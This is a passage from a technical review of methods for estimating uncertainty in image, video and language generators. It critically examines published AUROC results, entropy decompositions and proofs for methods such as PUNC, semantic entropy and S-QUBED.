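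The unfamiliar subjects were chosen because images of them are rare in LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images used to train many diffusion models. Every prompt in this set is labelled unfamiliar, even a microscopy prompt that a model handles well.

The four generators were Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, PixArt-Σ and SDXS, which generates in a single step. All four are several generations old, so the figures may not hold for current systems. Each AUROC below compares one problem set with the normal prompts, and a value above 50% means the problem prompts tended to get higher uncertainty scores.

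### Unfamiliar subjects

The table gives average AUROCs for the unfamiliar subjects, with Molmo as PUNC's captioner.

| Method | Microscopy | Remote sensing | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2XDM, MSE | 46.58% | 38.64% | 52.37% |
| 2XDM, LPIPS | 23.90% | 40.63% | 32.11% |
| DDPM-OOD, MSE | 66.29% | 73.07% | 72.64% |
| DDPM-OOD, LPIPS | 21.65% | 82.59% | 37.67% |
| LMD, MSE | 56.17% | 72.59% | 69.68% |
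| LMD, LPIPS | 22.79% | 85.39% | 41.93% |
| PUNC, ROUGE-L recall | 90.75% | 89.04% | 57.01% |
| PUNC, BERTScore recall | 89.28% | 73.60% | 56.96% |

PUNC is far ahead on microscopy. Its lead on remote sensing is smaller than it appears, because the repair methods have no results for SDXS, so their averages cover only three generators. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DDPM-OOD with LPIPS scored 86.11% and PUNC with ROUGE-L scored 83.63%. On SDXL, LMD with LPIPS scored 86.60% and PUNC scored 85.68%. Most of PUNC's advantage comes from PixArt-Σ, where it scored 97.01% and the best repair method scored 90.65%.

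On texture, PUNC did well only with PixArt-Σ (84.10%) and was close to chance with the other three generators. Franchi and colleagues suspect that the generators may have seen texture images in training. The published examples fit this explanation. For a prompt describing a wall or fabric covered in cracks, Molmo captioned the SDXS image as a dry, cracked, grey surface. If the generators can draw textures, the label "unfamiliar" is wrong and PUNC should score near 50%. DDPM-OOD's 72.64% would then reflect something other than missing knowledge.

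PUNC's ROUGE-L scores were highest for PixArt-Σ on all three subjects. PixArt-Σ accepts prompts of up to 300 tokens, while the other three generators stop at 77. A caption can't match prompt details that the generator never received, so the limit may affect the scores, but no experiment separates its effect from that of other differences between the models.

A more worrying difference is that GPT-4 wrote the normal prompts, while the vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT wrote those for the unfamiliar subjects, in a long-winded and hesitant style. The tissue prompt includes the phrase "possibly from a histological slide" and a remark about what such samples typically contain. No image can depict "possibly", so phrases like this lower recall even if the image is right.

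The effect is visible when LLaVA-NeXT also writes the captions. Its caption of SDXL's tissue image repeats one sentence of the prompt word for word, whereas Molmo's describes red oval objects with white patterns. The average ROUGE-L score for microscopy was 68.95% with LLaVA-NeXT and 90.75% with Molmo. Part of that gap may exist because LLaVA-NeXT's captions match its own phrasing in the prompts. A fairer test would have a single model write all the prompts in the same style and to the same length.

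### When ignorance looks consistent

2XDM's AUROC of 23.90% on microscopy is much worse than guessing. In about 76 of 100 random pairings of a microscopy prompt with an ordinary prompt, the two images generated for the microscopy prompt were more alike than the two for the ordinary prompt. This contradicts the premise that a model generates more varied images when it has more uncertainty about the prompt. For SDXL on remote sensing, 2XDM with MSE had an AUROC of only 9.28%.

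Two images are a small sample, so Franchi and colleagues also compared all pairs among seven images per prompt. The baseline figures in this experiment match those for PixArt-Σ. With LPIPS, the AUROC on microscopy fell from 24.32% with two images to 11.64% with seven. The reversal became clearer with more images, as one would expect if it is real.

Images generated from a prompt about tissue probably look alike because of their subject. They are usually filled with small repeated shapes, and two such images look similar wherever each shape happens to be. A detailed prompt about a dog in a garden still leaves the dog's pose, the lighting and the background open, so its images can differ more. The generator may also repeat the same mistake. If it draws grey pebbles for every tissue prompt, the images will be similar even though they don't match the prompt.

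Reversing the score would turn 23.90% into about 76%, but the right direction changes from case to case, so a user without labelled examples could not know whether to reverse it. With MSE on remote sensing, 2XDM scored 60.13% on SDXS and 9.28% on SDXL. Results for the repair methods vary as much. On SDXL, LMD with LPIPS scored 86.60% for remote sensing and 5.75% for microscopy. The choice of measure can also reverse a result. For microscopy on SDXL, DDPM-OOD scored 87.39% with MSE and 18.09% with LPIPS.

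Comparing the images by meaning helps somewhat. When Franchi and colleagues replaced pixels with CLIP's image vectors, 2XDM's score on PixArt-Σ rose from 35.43% to 62.84% for microscopy and from 56.52% to 66.01% for remote sensing, but stayed near 50% for texture. *GRADE* provides a more detailed measure without reference images. It estimates how often each value of an attribute, such as the shape of generated cookies, occurs and computes the entropy of that distribution. This should capture dispersion better than pixels do.

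Dispersion also depends on how varied a generator's images usually are. Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *DIMCIM*, note that recent models have gained quality and consistency but lost diversity, and Wiles, Kajić and colleagues (2025) find that current models often generate homogeneous images. If a model always draws red apples, that is not necessarily evidence that the user wants a red one. Ospanov, Jalali and Farnia (2025), in *Scendi Score*, try to separate the variety that comes from the prompt from the variety intrinsic to the model. Without such a correction, 2XDM scores are hard to compare across generators.

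Dispersion works much better when the condition allows only one right output. *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis* (Ou, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) studies a diffusion model that converts an ordinary CT scan of the abdomen into one that looks as if the patient had received a contrast dye. The test patients also had real scans with dye, so the generated scans could be checked against them. One of the paper's six uncertainty measures, a larger version of 2XDM, generates 400 images from different initial noise and computes the variance at each pixel.

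Ou and colleagues judged correctness by how well the aorta's blood channel in the generated image overlapped with the real one, on a scale from 0 to 1. In 1,316 test slices from 20 patients, the variance detected severe failures (overlap below 0.65) with an AUROC above 0.9. It also tended to be higher for scans with stents, which were absent from the training data (AUROC 0.79 to 0.85). It was less useful for ranking good images.

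2XDM's premise is reasonable for tasks such as medical image conversion. A patient has only one aorta, so if two generated versions put its wall in different places, at least one is wrong. The premise is weak for the short captions that people type into image generators, because two different pictures of a dog can both fit the caption.

### Vague prompts and long captions

For the vague, adversarial and corrupted prompts, which Franchi and colleagues class as aleatoric, PUNC uses precision instead of recall.

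| Method | Vague | Adversarial | Corrupted, level 1 | Corrupted, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2XDM, MSE | 58.74% | 54.58% | 49.26% | 54.00% |
| 2XDM, LPIPS | 50.98% | 48.28% | 46.40% | 56.01% |
| DDPM-OOD, LPIPS | 42.88% | 47.88% | 53.02% | 50.49% |
| LMD, LPIPS | 42.55% | 46.21% | 49.90% | 49.24% |
| PUNC, ROUGE-L precision | 100.00% | 66.83% | 34.07% | 34.12% |
| PUNC, BERTScore precision | 58.96% | 66.18% | 74.00% | 74.06% |

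The perfect score on vague prompts probably has little to do with uncertainty. The longest common subsequence can't be longer than the prompt, so ROUGE-L precision can't exceed $|P|/|D|$, the prompt's length divided by the caption's. Molmo's published captions run from about 50 to 160 words. With a 100-word caption, the precision for "An image of a goldfish" is at most 5%, while a detailed 50-word prompt could in principle reach 50%. The 5% limit would hold even if the generator drew a flawless goldfish or the image were a real photograph. Counting the words in the prompt might separate the two sets just as well.

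BERTScore gives partial credit to words without an exact match, so length should matter less, and its AUROC is only 58.96%. That figure should be treated with caution, because the supplement lists identical BERTScore precision results for Molmo and another captioner, Llama 3.2 Vision, across all four generators and all the vague, adversarial and corrupted prompts. This is probably a copying error, and it is unclear which captioner the results belong to. With LLaVA-NeXT, BERTScore precision reached 99.01% on the vague prompts, so length may affect it too.

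To test whether recall suits epistemic uncertainty and precision suits aleatoric uncertainty, Franchi and colleagues divided the AUROC for BERTScore recall by the AUROC for BERTScore precision. As they predicted, the ratio was above 1 for microscopy (2.25), remote sensing (1.65) and texture (1.12), and below 1 for vague prompts (0.06) and for adversarial and corrupted prompts (between 0.30 and 0.45).

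Prompt length is a simpler explanation that also fits the ratio for vague prompts. Combined with the 58.96% for precision, the ratio implies an AUROC of about 4% for recall, so vague prompts nearly always had higher recall than detailed ones. A long caption will easily include the one object named in a short prompt. Short prompts therefore raise recall and lower precision even if the model's uncertainty is the same for both kinds of prompt.

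### Mistakes in the prompt

On corrupted prompts, the ranking of the two text measures reverses. BERTScore precision reaches 74%, while ROUGE-L precision falls to 34%, well below chance. Franchi and colleagues suggest that BERTScore may suit corrupted prompts better because it captures meaning despite errors in spelling and grammar. A user would therefore need to know what is wrong with a prompt before choosing the measure that detects it.

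The AUROC of 34% means that the captions matched the corrupted prompts better than the normal ones. This is strange because ROUGE-L counts only exact matches, so misspelled words should lower the precision of corrupted prompts and push the AUROC above 50%. Franchi and colleagues used a language model to write the corrupted prompts, and it may have changed their length or style as well as their spelling.

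The second level of corruption removes half of the words, which should change the comparison with the caption considerably, yet PUNC's average with Molmo changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on either measure. With LLaVA-NeXT on SDXS, by contrast, BERTScore precision fell from 60.71% to 33.19%. The nearly identical figures for Molmo may come from a mistake in the data and are poor evidence that PUNC is robust to missing words.

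Even the 74% might reflect the misspellings themselves rather than any difficulty the generator had with the prompts. Suppose someone types "fis" and the generator correctly draws a fish. The captioner writes "fish", which doesn't match "fis" exactly and may also get a low BERTScore against it. PUNC then assigns high uncertainty to a prompt that the generator handled well. To rule this out, one could compare the caption with a corrected prompt, or compare PUNC with a spelling checker.

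### A misleading column

Franchi and colleagues also report AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision here refers to the classification of prompts, not of captions. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on which class counts as positive and how common that class is. A random score has an AUPR equal to the share of positives.

The AUPRs reported for 2XDM and PUNC appear to use different positive classes. There are 5,000 texture prompts and 20,000 normal ones, so guessing gives an AUPR of 20% if texture is the positive class and 80% if normal is. On SDXL, 2XDM with MSE had an AUROC of 51.23% and an AUPR of 21.29%, while PUNC with ROUGE-L had an AUROC of 50.71% and an AUPR of 80.05%. Both methods are therefore close to guessing, even though PUNC's AUPR is almost 60 points higher.

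The vague prompts show the same pattern. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, PUNC with BERTScore had an AUROC of 37.35%, which is worse than guessing, and an AUPR of 86.51%. DDPM-OOD with MSE had an AUROC of 50.07% and an AUPR of 9.29%. Normal prompts make up 91% of that comparison and vague ones 9%, so the positive class seems to have been the problem prompts for the older methods and the normal prompts for PUNC.

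The AUPR columns therefore can't show which method is better. Neither can FPR95, which also changes when the positive and negative classes are swapped. AUROC stays the same as long as the direction of the score is reversed too, so the comparisons above use AUROC.

### The model's uncertainty or one image's accuracy?

As tested, PUNC generates one image and checks whether it fits the prompt. Arguably, this measures the faithfulness of the image, as a CLIP score does, and not the uncertainty of the model. For example, a generator asked for a camel might draw one nine times out of ten but draw a horse in the one image that PUNC checks.

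The best reply is that the average over many images is a property of the prompt and the model. If $S$ is the similarity between the prompt and the caption $\hat{c}(x)$, one can define

$$U(c) = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid c)}\left[S\left(c, \hat{c}(x)\right)\right]$$

A single image gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of $U(c)$, and more images would reduce the noise. Unlike dispersion, $U(c)$ can reveal a consistent mistake. If every request for Jeff Einstein produced an image of Albert Einstein, PUNC could detect the wrong first name.

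There is some evidence that such failures come from the model and not just from chance in a single image. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) identifies concepts that particular generators seem to suppress and tests them with 50 prompts per concept and five images per prompt. The generators sometimes drew a fragment, such as the string of a bird feeder, but generally failed to draw the whole object. Low recall across 250 images of a concept is fairly strong evidence of missing knowledge, which a single image can't provide.

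$U(c)$ is best described as an expected error, estimated by a second model. It does not separate what the generator has learned from the randomness in its outputs, and it changes with the captioner even when the generator stays the same. On microscopy, PUNC's average ROUGE-L score was 90.75% with Molmo but 47.01% with Llama 3.2 Vision. On texture, Llama had the better BERTScore recall, at 68.71% against Molmo's 56.96%.

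Captioners also make mistakes. In one example from Franchi and colleagues, Molmo described the small spheres in a still image as shifting and rearranging themselves. Such invented details lower precision, and PUNC attributes the drop to the generator. It does the same when recall falls because the captioner fails to recognise the subject. Molmo recognised Kishida Fumio in only a third of real photographs of him, so even a perfect generated portrait would often have failed.

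Combining captioners reduces this dependence. When Franchi and colleagues averaged the BERTScore recall from LLaVA-NeXT, Molmo and Qwen2-VL, the AUROC on what appears to be PixArt-Σ rose from 84.40% to 91.20% for texture and from 91.93% to 94.00% for remote sensing. Another option is to give less weight to words the captioner is unsure of. *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (2024) finds that a captioner's confidence in each word helps to identify invented content. The paper uses this confidence to clean up training captions, but it could also be used to weight the words in PUNC's precision.

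*Pinocchio* (2026), a method for estimating whether a model's answer is correct, takes a more direct approach and uses the question "Does this image accurately depict" followed by the prompt. On 3,750 samples from five image generators, in which people had labelled 27 kinds of failure, it reached an AUROC of 0.736 without training on generated images. When it was trained on four of the generators and tested on the fifth, with each generator held out in turn, its AUROC averaged 0.953.

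These figures are not comparable with PUNC's. *Pinocchio* has to separate right images from wrong ones, as judged by people, whereas PUNC's task is to separate microscopy prompts from prompts about everyday objects. Differences in length or style can make that possible even if the images are fine. The direct question avoids penalising an image for harmless details that the prompt did not mention, but it does not show whether a wrong image came from an unclear prompt or from missing knowledge.

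Other recent methods measure uncertainty inside the generator, without a captioner. Jazbec and colleagues compute a score for each image that mainly reflects epistemic uncertainty, because they fix the term for random variation at a small constant. Berry and colleagues instead estimate uncertainty for a prompt, by measuring disagreement between parts of the generator before it has finished an image.

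## Clarifying, rewording or extending the prompt

2XDM checks whether several outputs for one prompt agree. This is easier with text than with images, because a program can test whether two sentences mean the same thing. Later methods also change the prompt and measure how the outputs change.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy, the measure that Kuhn and colleagues introduced, takes three steps. A program samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups instead of over the exact wordings:

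$$SE(c) = -\sum_k p(k \mid c)\,\log p(k \mid c), \qquad p(k \mid c) = \sum_{x \in k} p(x \mid c)$$

Here $k$ is a group of answers with the same meaning. Two answers are in the same group if each logically implies the other in the context of the question. A smaller language model, trained to recognise such implications, checks both directions. On 300 hand-labelled answers, it was right 92.7% of the time for one set of questions and 95.5% for another.

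Implementing the last step requires care, because the estimator in the original paper, read literally, gives every group the same weight. In the example about the capital of France, that would produce an entropy of 1.20 instead of 0.33, because the unlikely "London" would count as much as "Paris". *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) also uses a simpler version, in which the probability of a meaning is its share of the sampled answers. This version performs about as well and doesn't need the model's token probabilities.

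Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. When they asked a model the same question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten sampled answers per question, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 79.0%, compared with 69.1% for ordinary entropy over wordings.

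The grouping can still go wrong. One model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, and the program treated these as different meanings and reported uncertainty. How finely to divide meanings depends on what the person asking wants to know.

### One number for several problems

Semantic entropy is the total $H(x \mid c)$, measured over meanings for one fixed model. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) identifies it with the aleatoric term in decomposition (b), because there is no disagreement between models to measure when there is only one. But missing knowledge can raise semantic entropy, as in the question about sotorasib, and so can ambiguity or output variability.

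Hou and colleagues tested whether semantic entropy reveals ambiguity, using 200 questions from AmbigQA, where annotators had marked the ambiguous ones. Semantic entropy separated ambiguous from clear questions with an AUROC of 54.9%, barely better than guessing. Some clear questions are hard, so the answers vary. A model may also silently pick one reading of an ambiguous question, so that its answers agree.

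### Adding clarifications

Hou and colleagues isolate ambiguity by estimating the mutual information in decomposition (c). A language model writes several clarifications of the question, and the model under test answers each clarified version. They also prompt a language model to group the answers by meaning. The estimate is the entropy of the average answer distribution minus the average entropy of the distributions for each clarified version.

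One AmbigQA question asks for the lowest number on the FM dial. The answer depends on the country, so clarifications that name different countries lead to different answers and a high score.

Hou and colleagues also built AmbigInst, a set of tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions. The table gives the AUROC for recognising ambiguity in both sets, with GPT-3.5 as the model under test.

| Score | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
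|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 54.9% | 66.0% |
| Asking the model how ambiguous the input is | 55.0% | 57.9% |
| Mutual information, clarifications by a GPT model | 71.7% | 81.3% |
| Mutual information, clarifications by a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 67.1% | not tested |
| Mutual information, clarifications supplied with the dataset | 89.8% | 96.7% |

The improvement over semantic entropy is large, and most of the remaining difficulty seems to be in writing good clarifications. Using the dataset's own clarifications raises the AUROC on AmbigQA by another 18 points, but new prompts don't come with clarifications. Some ambiguities in AmbigQA are subtle enough that a person would notice them only after reading one or more Wikipedia pages, so a language model can easily miss them.

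The mutual information averaged 0.28 for clear AmbigQA questions when GPT-4 wrote the clarifications and 0.55 when Llama did, compared with 0.67 and 0.91 for ambiguous questions. Hou and colleagues expected it to approach zero for clear questions, which need no clarification. One likely reason for the higher values is that the clarifying model adds unnecessary details. Chance also contributes, because two samples of ten answers will rarely match exactly even if they come from the same distribution. A developer would therefore have to use labelled examples to set the threshold for "ambiguous" separately for each clarifying model.

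Clarifying the clarified questions again gave a much lower score, which suggests that the first round had resolved most of the ambiguity the clarifying model could detect. This check cannot reveal ambiguities that the model missed both times.

### Rewording without changing the meaning

In a separate experiment on detecting wrong answers, Hou and colleagues asked the language model to rephrase the questions instead of clarifying them. The formula stays the same, but a high score means something different. Clarifying a question narrows it and may change the right answer, whereas rephrasing keeps its meaning, so any systematic change in the answers comes from the model.

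*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied paraphrases in detail. One of its questions is who was British prime minister after Arthur Balfour, and a paraphrase is who succeeded Balfour. A model that responds to the meaning should give the same distribution of answers to both.

Instead of grouping answers, they convert each one into a vector $e(x)$ that represents its meaning. This allows two answers to be partly similar. They then apply the law of total variance, decomposition (a), with the wording $w$ in place of the model parameters, and add up the variances over all the coordinates of the vector:

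$$\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(e) = \mathbb{E}_w\left[\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(e \mid w)\right] + \mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}_w\left(\mathbb{E}[e \mid w]\right)$$

The left side is the total spread of the answers. The first term on the right is the average spread of answers to the same wording, and the last is the spread between the average answers to different wordings.

Cox and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the first 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and used the total variance to predict which answers were wrong. The AUROC was 79.0% with six answers to one wording and 84.9% with one answer to each of six wordings. For semantic entropy, the AUROC rose from 75.6% to 80.3%. On Natural Questions, the AUROC for the total variance rose less, from 66.8% to 69.6%. Cox and colleagues call this better calibration, although AUROC measures only how well the score ranks wrong answers above correct ones.

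Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes a language model's choices more random, also improved the AUROC, but it made the answers less accurate, whereas paraphrasing did not. A new wording therefore seems to give information that another sample from the old wording would not, and writing paraphrases takes little effort. With twelve answers in total, sampling three from each of four wordings gave the best result, 87.4%.

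Cox and colleagues also compared Llama 2 before and after the training that turns it into a chat assistant. Differences between wordings accounted for a larger share of the total variance in the chat model. On TriviaQA, with two wordings and six answers per wording, the share was 38.0% for the chat model and 34.0% for the base model. They would expect a share of one sixth, or 16.7%, even from a model that ignores wording, because averages of six random answers still differ a little by chance.

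The comparison of shares has a flaw. To avoid dividing zero by zero, the formula adds a small constant to the numerator and twice that constant to the denominator:

$$\rho = \frac{U_{\text{between}} + \epsilon}{U_{\text{total}} + 2\epsilon}$$

If all twelve answers agree, both variances are zero and $\rho$ is 50%. A chat model that often repeats the same answer could therefore have a higher average share without being more sensitive to wording. The data are consistent with this, since the gap between the models nearly disappears (53.5% against 52.8%) when there are six wordings with two answers each, where the expected share is also 50%.

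The gains in AUROC are better evidence that the chat model is more sensitive to wording. As the number of wordings rose from one to six, with twelve answers in total, the chat model's AUROC on TriviaQA increased from 79.2% to 83.6%, but the base model's increased only from 87.5% to 88.1%.

Cox and colleagues call the spread between wordings epistemic, whereas Hou and colleagues call the spread between clarifications aleatoric. Both choices are reasonable for what they vary, but the results depend on whether the program that rewrites the prompt keeps paraphrases distinct from clarifications. If a supposed paraphrase of "Who is the president of this country?" mentions France, ambiguity will be mistaken for sensitivity to wording. The test that Kuhn and colleagues use for answers could help. A paraphrase and the original should imply each other, while a clarification should imply the original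 but not be implied by it.

### Telling the model more

In *Prompting the Unknown*, Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2024) examine how adding relevant information to the prompt affects the spread. The paper appeared in the Findings of the ACL in July 2026.

They picture a language model as working in stages. From the prompt $c$ it infers a task $u$, from the task it chooses the content $r$ of a response, and from the content it writes the response $x$. The entropy of the response then has an upper limit:

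$$H(x \mid c) \le H(u \mid c) + H(r \mid u) + H(x \mid r)$$

The first term on the right is uncertainty about the task that arises when the prompt gives too little information. The second reflects the quality of the model. The third combines real randomness in the task, such as a coin toss, with the many ways of phrasing one response. Zhang and colleagues call the first term epistemic, because more information in the prompt reduces it, and the other two aleatoric as long as the model stays fixed. Hou and colleagues instead call ambiguity in the prompt aleatoric.

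The main theorem in *Prompting the Unknown* states that the response entropy $H(x \mid c)$ strictly decreases as the prompt $c$ becomes more informative. The proof wrongly equates $H(x \mid c)$ with the average of $H(x \mid u)$ over tasks $u$, which leaves out the uncertainty about which task the prompt describes. Suppose a prompt fits two tasks equally well, and each task has only one possible response, different from the other's. The average entropy given the task is zero, but the entropy given the prompt is one bit.

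Extra information cannot raise entropy on average, but it can in a particular case. Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of a common disease and a 10% chance of a rare one, so the entropy is 0.47 bits. A test comes back positive for everyone with the rare disease and for one in nine people with the common one. A negative result, which occurs 80% of the time, removes all doubt. A positive result, which occurs 20% of the time, makes the two diseases equally likely and raises the entropy to one bit. The average entropy after the test is 0.2 bits. A rise in entropy after the user adds a detail therefore does not prove that the detail was irrelevant or that the model handled it badly.

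In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues gradually deleted sentences, facts or single tokens from 100 multiple-choice medical questions and sampled 100 answers to each version. As they removed more, accuracy fell and entropy rose in all the models they tested. The open model Gemma 2 27B did better with the full text than GPT-4o mini did with 80% of it or less, so missing information can matter more than the choice of model.

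These questions have one right answer, so a drop in entropy usually means progress towards it. Image prompts have no single right answer. Adding "brown" to the prompt about the teddy bears will make the images more alike, whether or not the model draws bears well. The change in spread shows that the word constrained the output, but it is little evidence of what the model knows.

### Letting a model extend its own examples

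People often give a language model a few solved examples before the real question, a practice called in-context learning. The examples indicate the task, but a short list may leave it uncertain. *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) measures this uncertainty by having the model write more examples for itself.

In one of their tasks, labelling news items, Llama 2 7B was given four examples with the labels Sports, Science, World and Business, and then had to label an item about British canoeists. Six of its 24 sampled answers were wrong, including "Olympics" and "Athletics". The examples were meant to indicate broader categories than these, though both would be sensible labels in a different scheme.

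The method works as follows:

1. Starting from the real examples, the model generates several more questions with answers. The longer list commits it to one version of the task.
2. The model answers the real question many times with the longer list, and the program records how probable each answer was. It then sets a threshold so that a chosen share $\epsilon$ of these answers falls below it.
3. The model answers the same question with only the real examples. The program counts the answers whose probability, computed with the longer list, is below the threshold.
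4. The program repeats all this with new invented examples and averages the counts.

The average estimates how often the model will give an answer that doesn't fit the task. If the real examples make the task clear, every invented continuation will follow the same rule and the answers will fit. If they don't, some continuations will use broad categories and others narrow ones, and an answer that fits one continuation will be improbable given another.

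The invented examples replace the plausible models in decomposition (b). If the model predicts as a consistent Bayesian reasoner would, generating a very long list of examples is equivalent to drawing one possible version of the task at random. Jesson and colleagues can therefore study uncertainty about the task without training several models. They also derive estimators for both terms of the decomposition.

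In experiments with artificial regression problems, where the true rate was known, the estimate followed it closely for short lists of examples but was too low for longer ones. For language tasks, Jesson and colleagues used ten extensions of five invented examples and 50 sampled answers at each stage, about 1,000 answers per question. They compared the estimate with the model's error rate, setting $\epsilon$ to 0.75. With a fixed set of labels, this high value means that if the most probable label makes up more than a quarter of the answers with the longer list, every less probable label counts as a hallucination.

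The estimate followed the error rate closely when the task was judging sentiment, separating subjective from objective sentences, or labelling news. It failed on a medical task and two tests of logical implication, where Llama 2 did little better than guessing. Jesson and colleagues expected this, since the method assumes that the model can represent the task. If it can't, the examples it invents are also unreliable, which makes the estimate least accurate when a warning is most needed.

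The method is also hard to apply to image generators. Most image prompts come without solved examples, and the calculation needs the probability of each output, which diffusion models don't readily provide.

### From text to video

Clarifications are easier to transfer because they require only a text prompt. Mei and colleagues use them in S-QUBED, which they describe as the first method for estimating the uncertainty of video models. A language model writes ten clarifications of the prompt, and the video model generates ten videos for each. The method needs no access to the video model's internals, but it requires 100 videos to score one prompt.

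S-QUBED produces two scores, which Mei and colleagues call aleatoric and epistemic. The first, $h(z \mid c)$, measures how much the clarifications of a prompt differ. For instance, "a cat doing something" might become a cat jumping, eating or meowing. The second, $h(x \mid z)$, measures how much the videos for one clarification differ, averaged over the ten clarifications.

To compute the scores, one pretrained model turns each clarification into a vector and another does the same for each video. S-QUBED uses only the direction of a vector, so every clarification or video becomes a point on a sphere. It then fits a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on a sphere. For a unit vector $v$ in $n$ dimensions, the density is

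$$f(v) = C_n(\kappa)\,\exp(\kappa\,\mu^\top v)$$

Here $\mu$ is the central direction, $\kappa$ is how tightly the points cluster around it, and $C_n(\kappa)$ makes the total probability equal to 1. The entropy is the average of $-\log f(v)$. The average of $\mu^\top v$ is a known function $W_n(\kappa)$, which is 0 for points spread evenly over the sphere and approaches 1 for points packed together, so

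$$h = -\log C_n(\kappa) - \kappa\,W_n(\kappa)$$

On a sphere in three dimensions, $h$ is 2.53 for an even spread, 0.54 for $\kappa = 10$ and −1.77 for $\kappa = 100$. Unlike the entropy of a list of possible answers, $h$ can be negative, and a value of zero does not mean certainty. It is useful for comparing prompts that went through the same procedure, but a single value means little by itself.

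A distribution with one peak is also a crude description of the videos generated from some prompts. If half of the videos show an animal bat and half a baseball bat, the centre of the fitted distribution lies between the two groups, where there may be no videos.

### Results on two video collections

Mei and colleagues tested S-QUBED with the video model Cosmos-Predict2 on captions from two collections of real videos, Panda-70M and VidGen-1M. They measured accuracy by using CLIP vectors to compare each generated video with the real video its caption came from, whereas the usual CLIP score compares an image with a text. This test therefore needs reference samples, although S-QUBED itself does not.

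Mei and colleagues then computed Kendall's rank correlation between uncertainty and accuracy, which depends on how often two prompts appear in the same order on both measures. All the correlations were negative, as they should be, and the table shows the confidence levels at which they differed from zero. For each separate score, Mei and colleagues used only prompts on which the other score was low.

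| Score | Panda-70M | VidGen-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of both scores | 99% | 89.9% |
| Spread of the clarifications, $h(z \mid c)$ | 94.5% | 92.3% |
| Spread of the videos for one clarification, $h(x \mid z)$ | 98.3% | 91.7% |

Two of the six results are significant at the usual 95% level, both on Panda-70M. Mei and colleagues note that VidGen-1M captions are all fairly detailed, which leaves less vagueness to detect and may explain the difference. They nevertheless describe the separate scores as significant on both collections.

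A confidence level also doesn't show how strong a correlation is. At 100 videos per prompt, the dataset's roughly 40,000 videos correspond to about 400 prompts, or about 200 per collection. With 200 prompts, a rank correlation of only −0.12 is enough to reach the 99% level. A correlation that weak would be little help in deciding whether to trust a particular prompt.

The choice of accuracy measure makes the results even less convincing. Mei and colleagues compared four measures on ten Panda-70M prompts that people had ranked by vagueness. Only the CLIP measure had a significant negative correlation with that ranking, so they used it for everything else. They therefore chose the measure because it falls as prompts become vaguer, then used it to test a score meant to rise with vagueness. Ten prompts are also very few for such a choice.

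Comparing with a single real video creates a similar difficulty. Suppose the caption is "a cat doing something" and the real video shows a cat eating. A perfect video of a cat jumping fits the caption but gets a low accuracy. Vague prompts would therefore tend to have low accuracy even if the video model never made a mistake. The negative correlation between the vagueness score and accuracy shows that the real video is hard to guess from a vague caption, but not that the output is bad. A fairer test would ask people whether each video satisfies its prompt.

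### A logarithm in the wrong place

Mei and colleagues add the two scores to get the total uncertainty of the video, and their Proposition 1 states that this is exact:

$$h(x \mid c) = h(x \mid z) + h(z \mid c)$$

The proof begins correctly. The entropy of the video is the average of $-\log p(x \mid c)$, and the probability of a video is an average over clarifications:

$$p(x \mid c) = \int p(x \mid z)\,p(z \mid c)\,dz$$

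Substituting this into the entropy should give

$$h(x \mid c) = -\iint p(x \mid z)\,p(z \mid c)\,\log\left[\int p(x \mid z')\,p(z' \mid c)\,dz'\right]dz\,dx$$

The next line of the proof instead has

$$-\iint p(x \mid z)\,p(z \mid c)\,\log\left[p(x \mid z)\,p(z \mid c)\right]dz\,dx$$

The derivation drops the integral inside the logarithm and keeps only the integrand. The logarithm of the product then splits into two logarithms, which gives the two scores. But $p(x \mid z)\,p(z \mid c)$ is the joint probability of a video and a clarification, so the result is their joint entropy, not the entropy of the video.

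The difference can be large. Suppose there are ten equally likely clarifications and the model generates the same video for all of them. The video has no uncertainty, but the formula gives $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits. Zhang and colleagues also add up entropies over intermediate stages, but they correctly treat the sum as an upper limit, where Mei and colleagues use an equals sign. With the continuous entropies in S-QUBED, the sum may not even be an upper limit, because the omitted term can be negative.

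Adding the two scores is also a problem in practice, because the size of each score depends on the number of dimensions in its embedding space. One score describes directions in a space of sentences and the other describes directions in a space of videos, so a different embedding model for either could change each score's weight in the total and reorder the prompts.

The two scores can also be used separately. $h(z \mid c)$ measures how much a language model's more specific versions of the prompt vary. It does not depend on the video model, so it is the same for a good generator and a bad one, and a system could compute it before making any video. $h(x \mid z)$ measures how much the videos still vary once the prompt is more specific. This variation can reflect missing knowledge, but also harmless variety in details the clarification leaves open.

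The 100 videos would also allow a correct total with little extra computation. One could average the ten fitted video distributions and compute the entropy of this mixture. Subtracting $h(x \mid z)$ from this total would estimate the mutual information between clarification and video, which is the ambiguity term in decomposition (c). This estimate would ignore differences between clarifications that don't affect the video, and all the quantities would refer to the same space.

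### Always Albert

Mei and colleagues expect a model's videos to vary when it lacks the relevant knowledge. They imagine a model trained only on cats and dogs that is asked for a roaring lion. It might produce a large cat meowing in a park in one video and a cat with a dog's bark in another. This variation would make $h(x \mid z)$ high, as intended.

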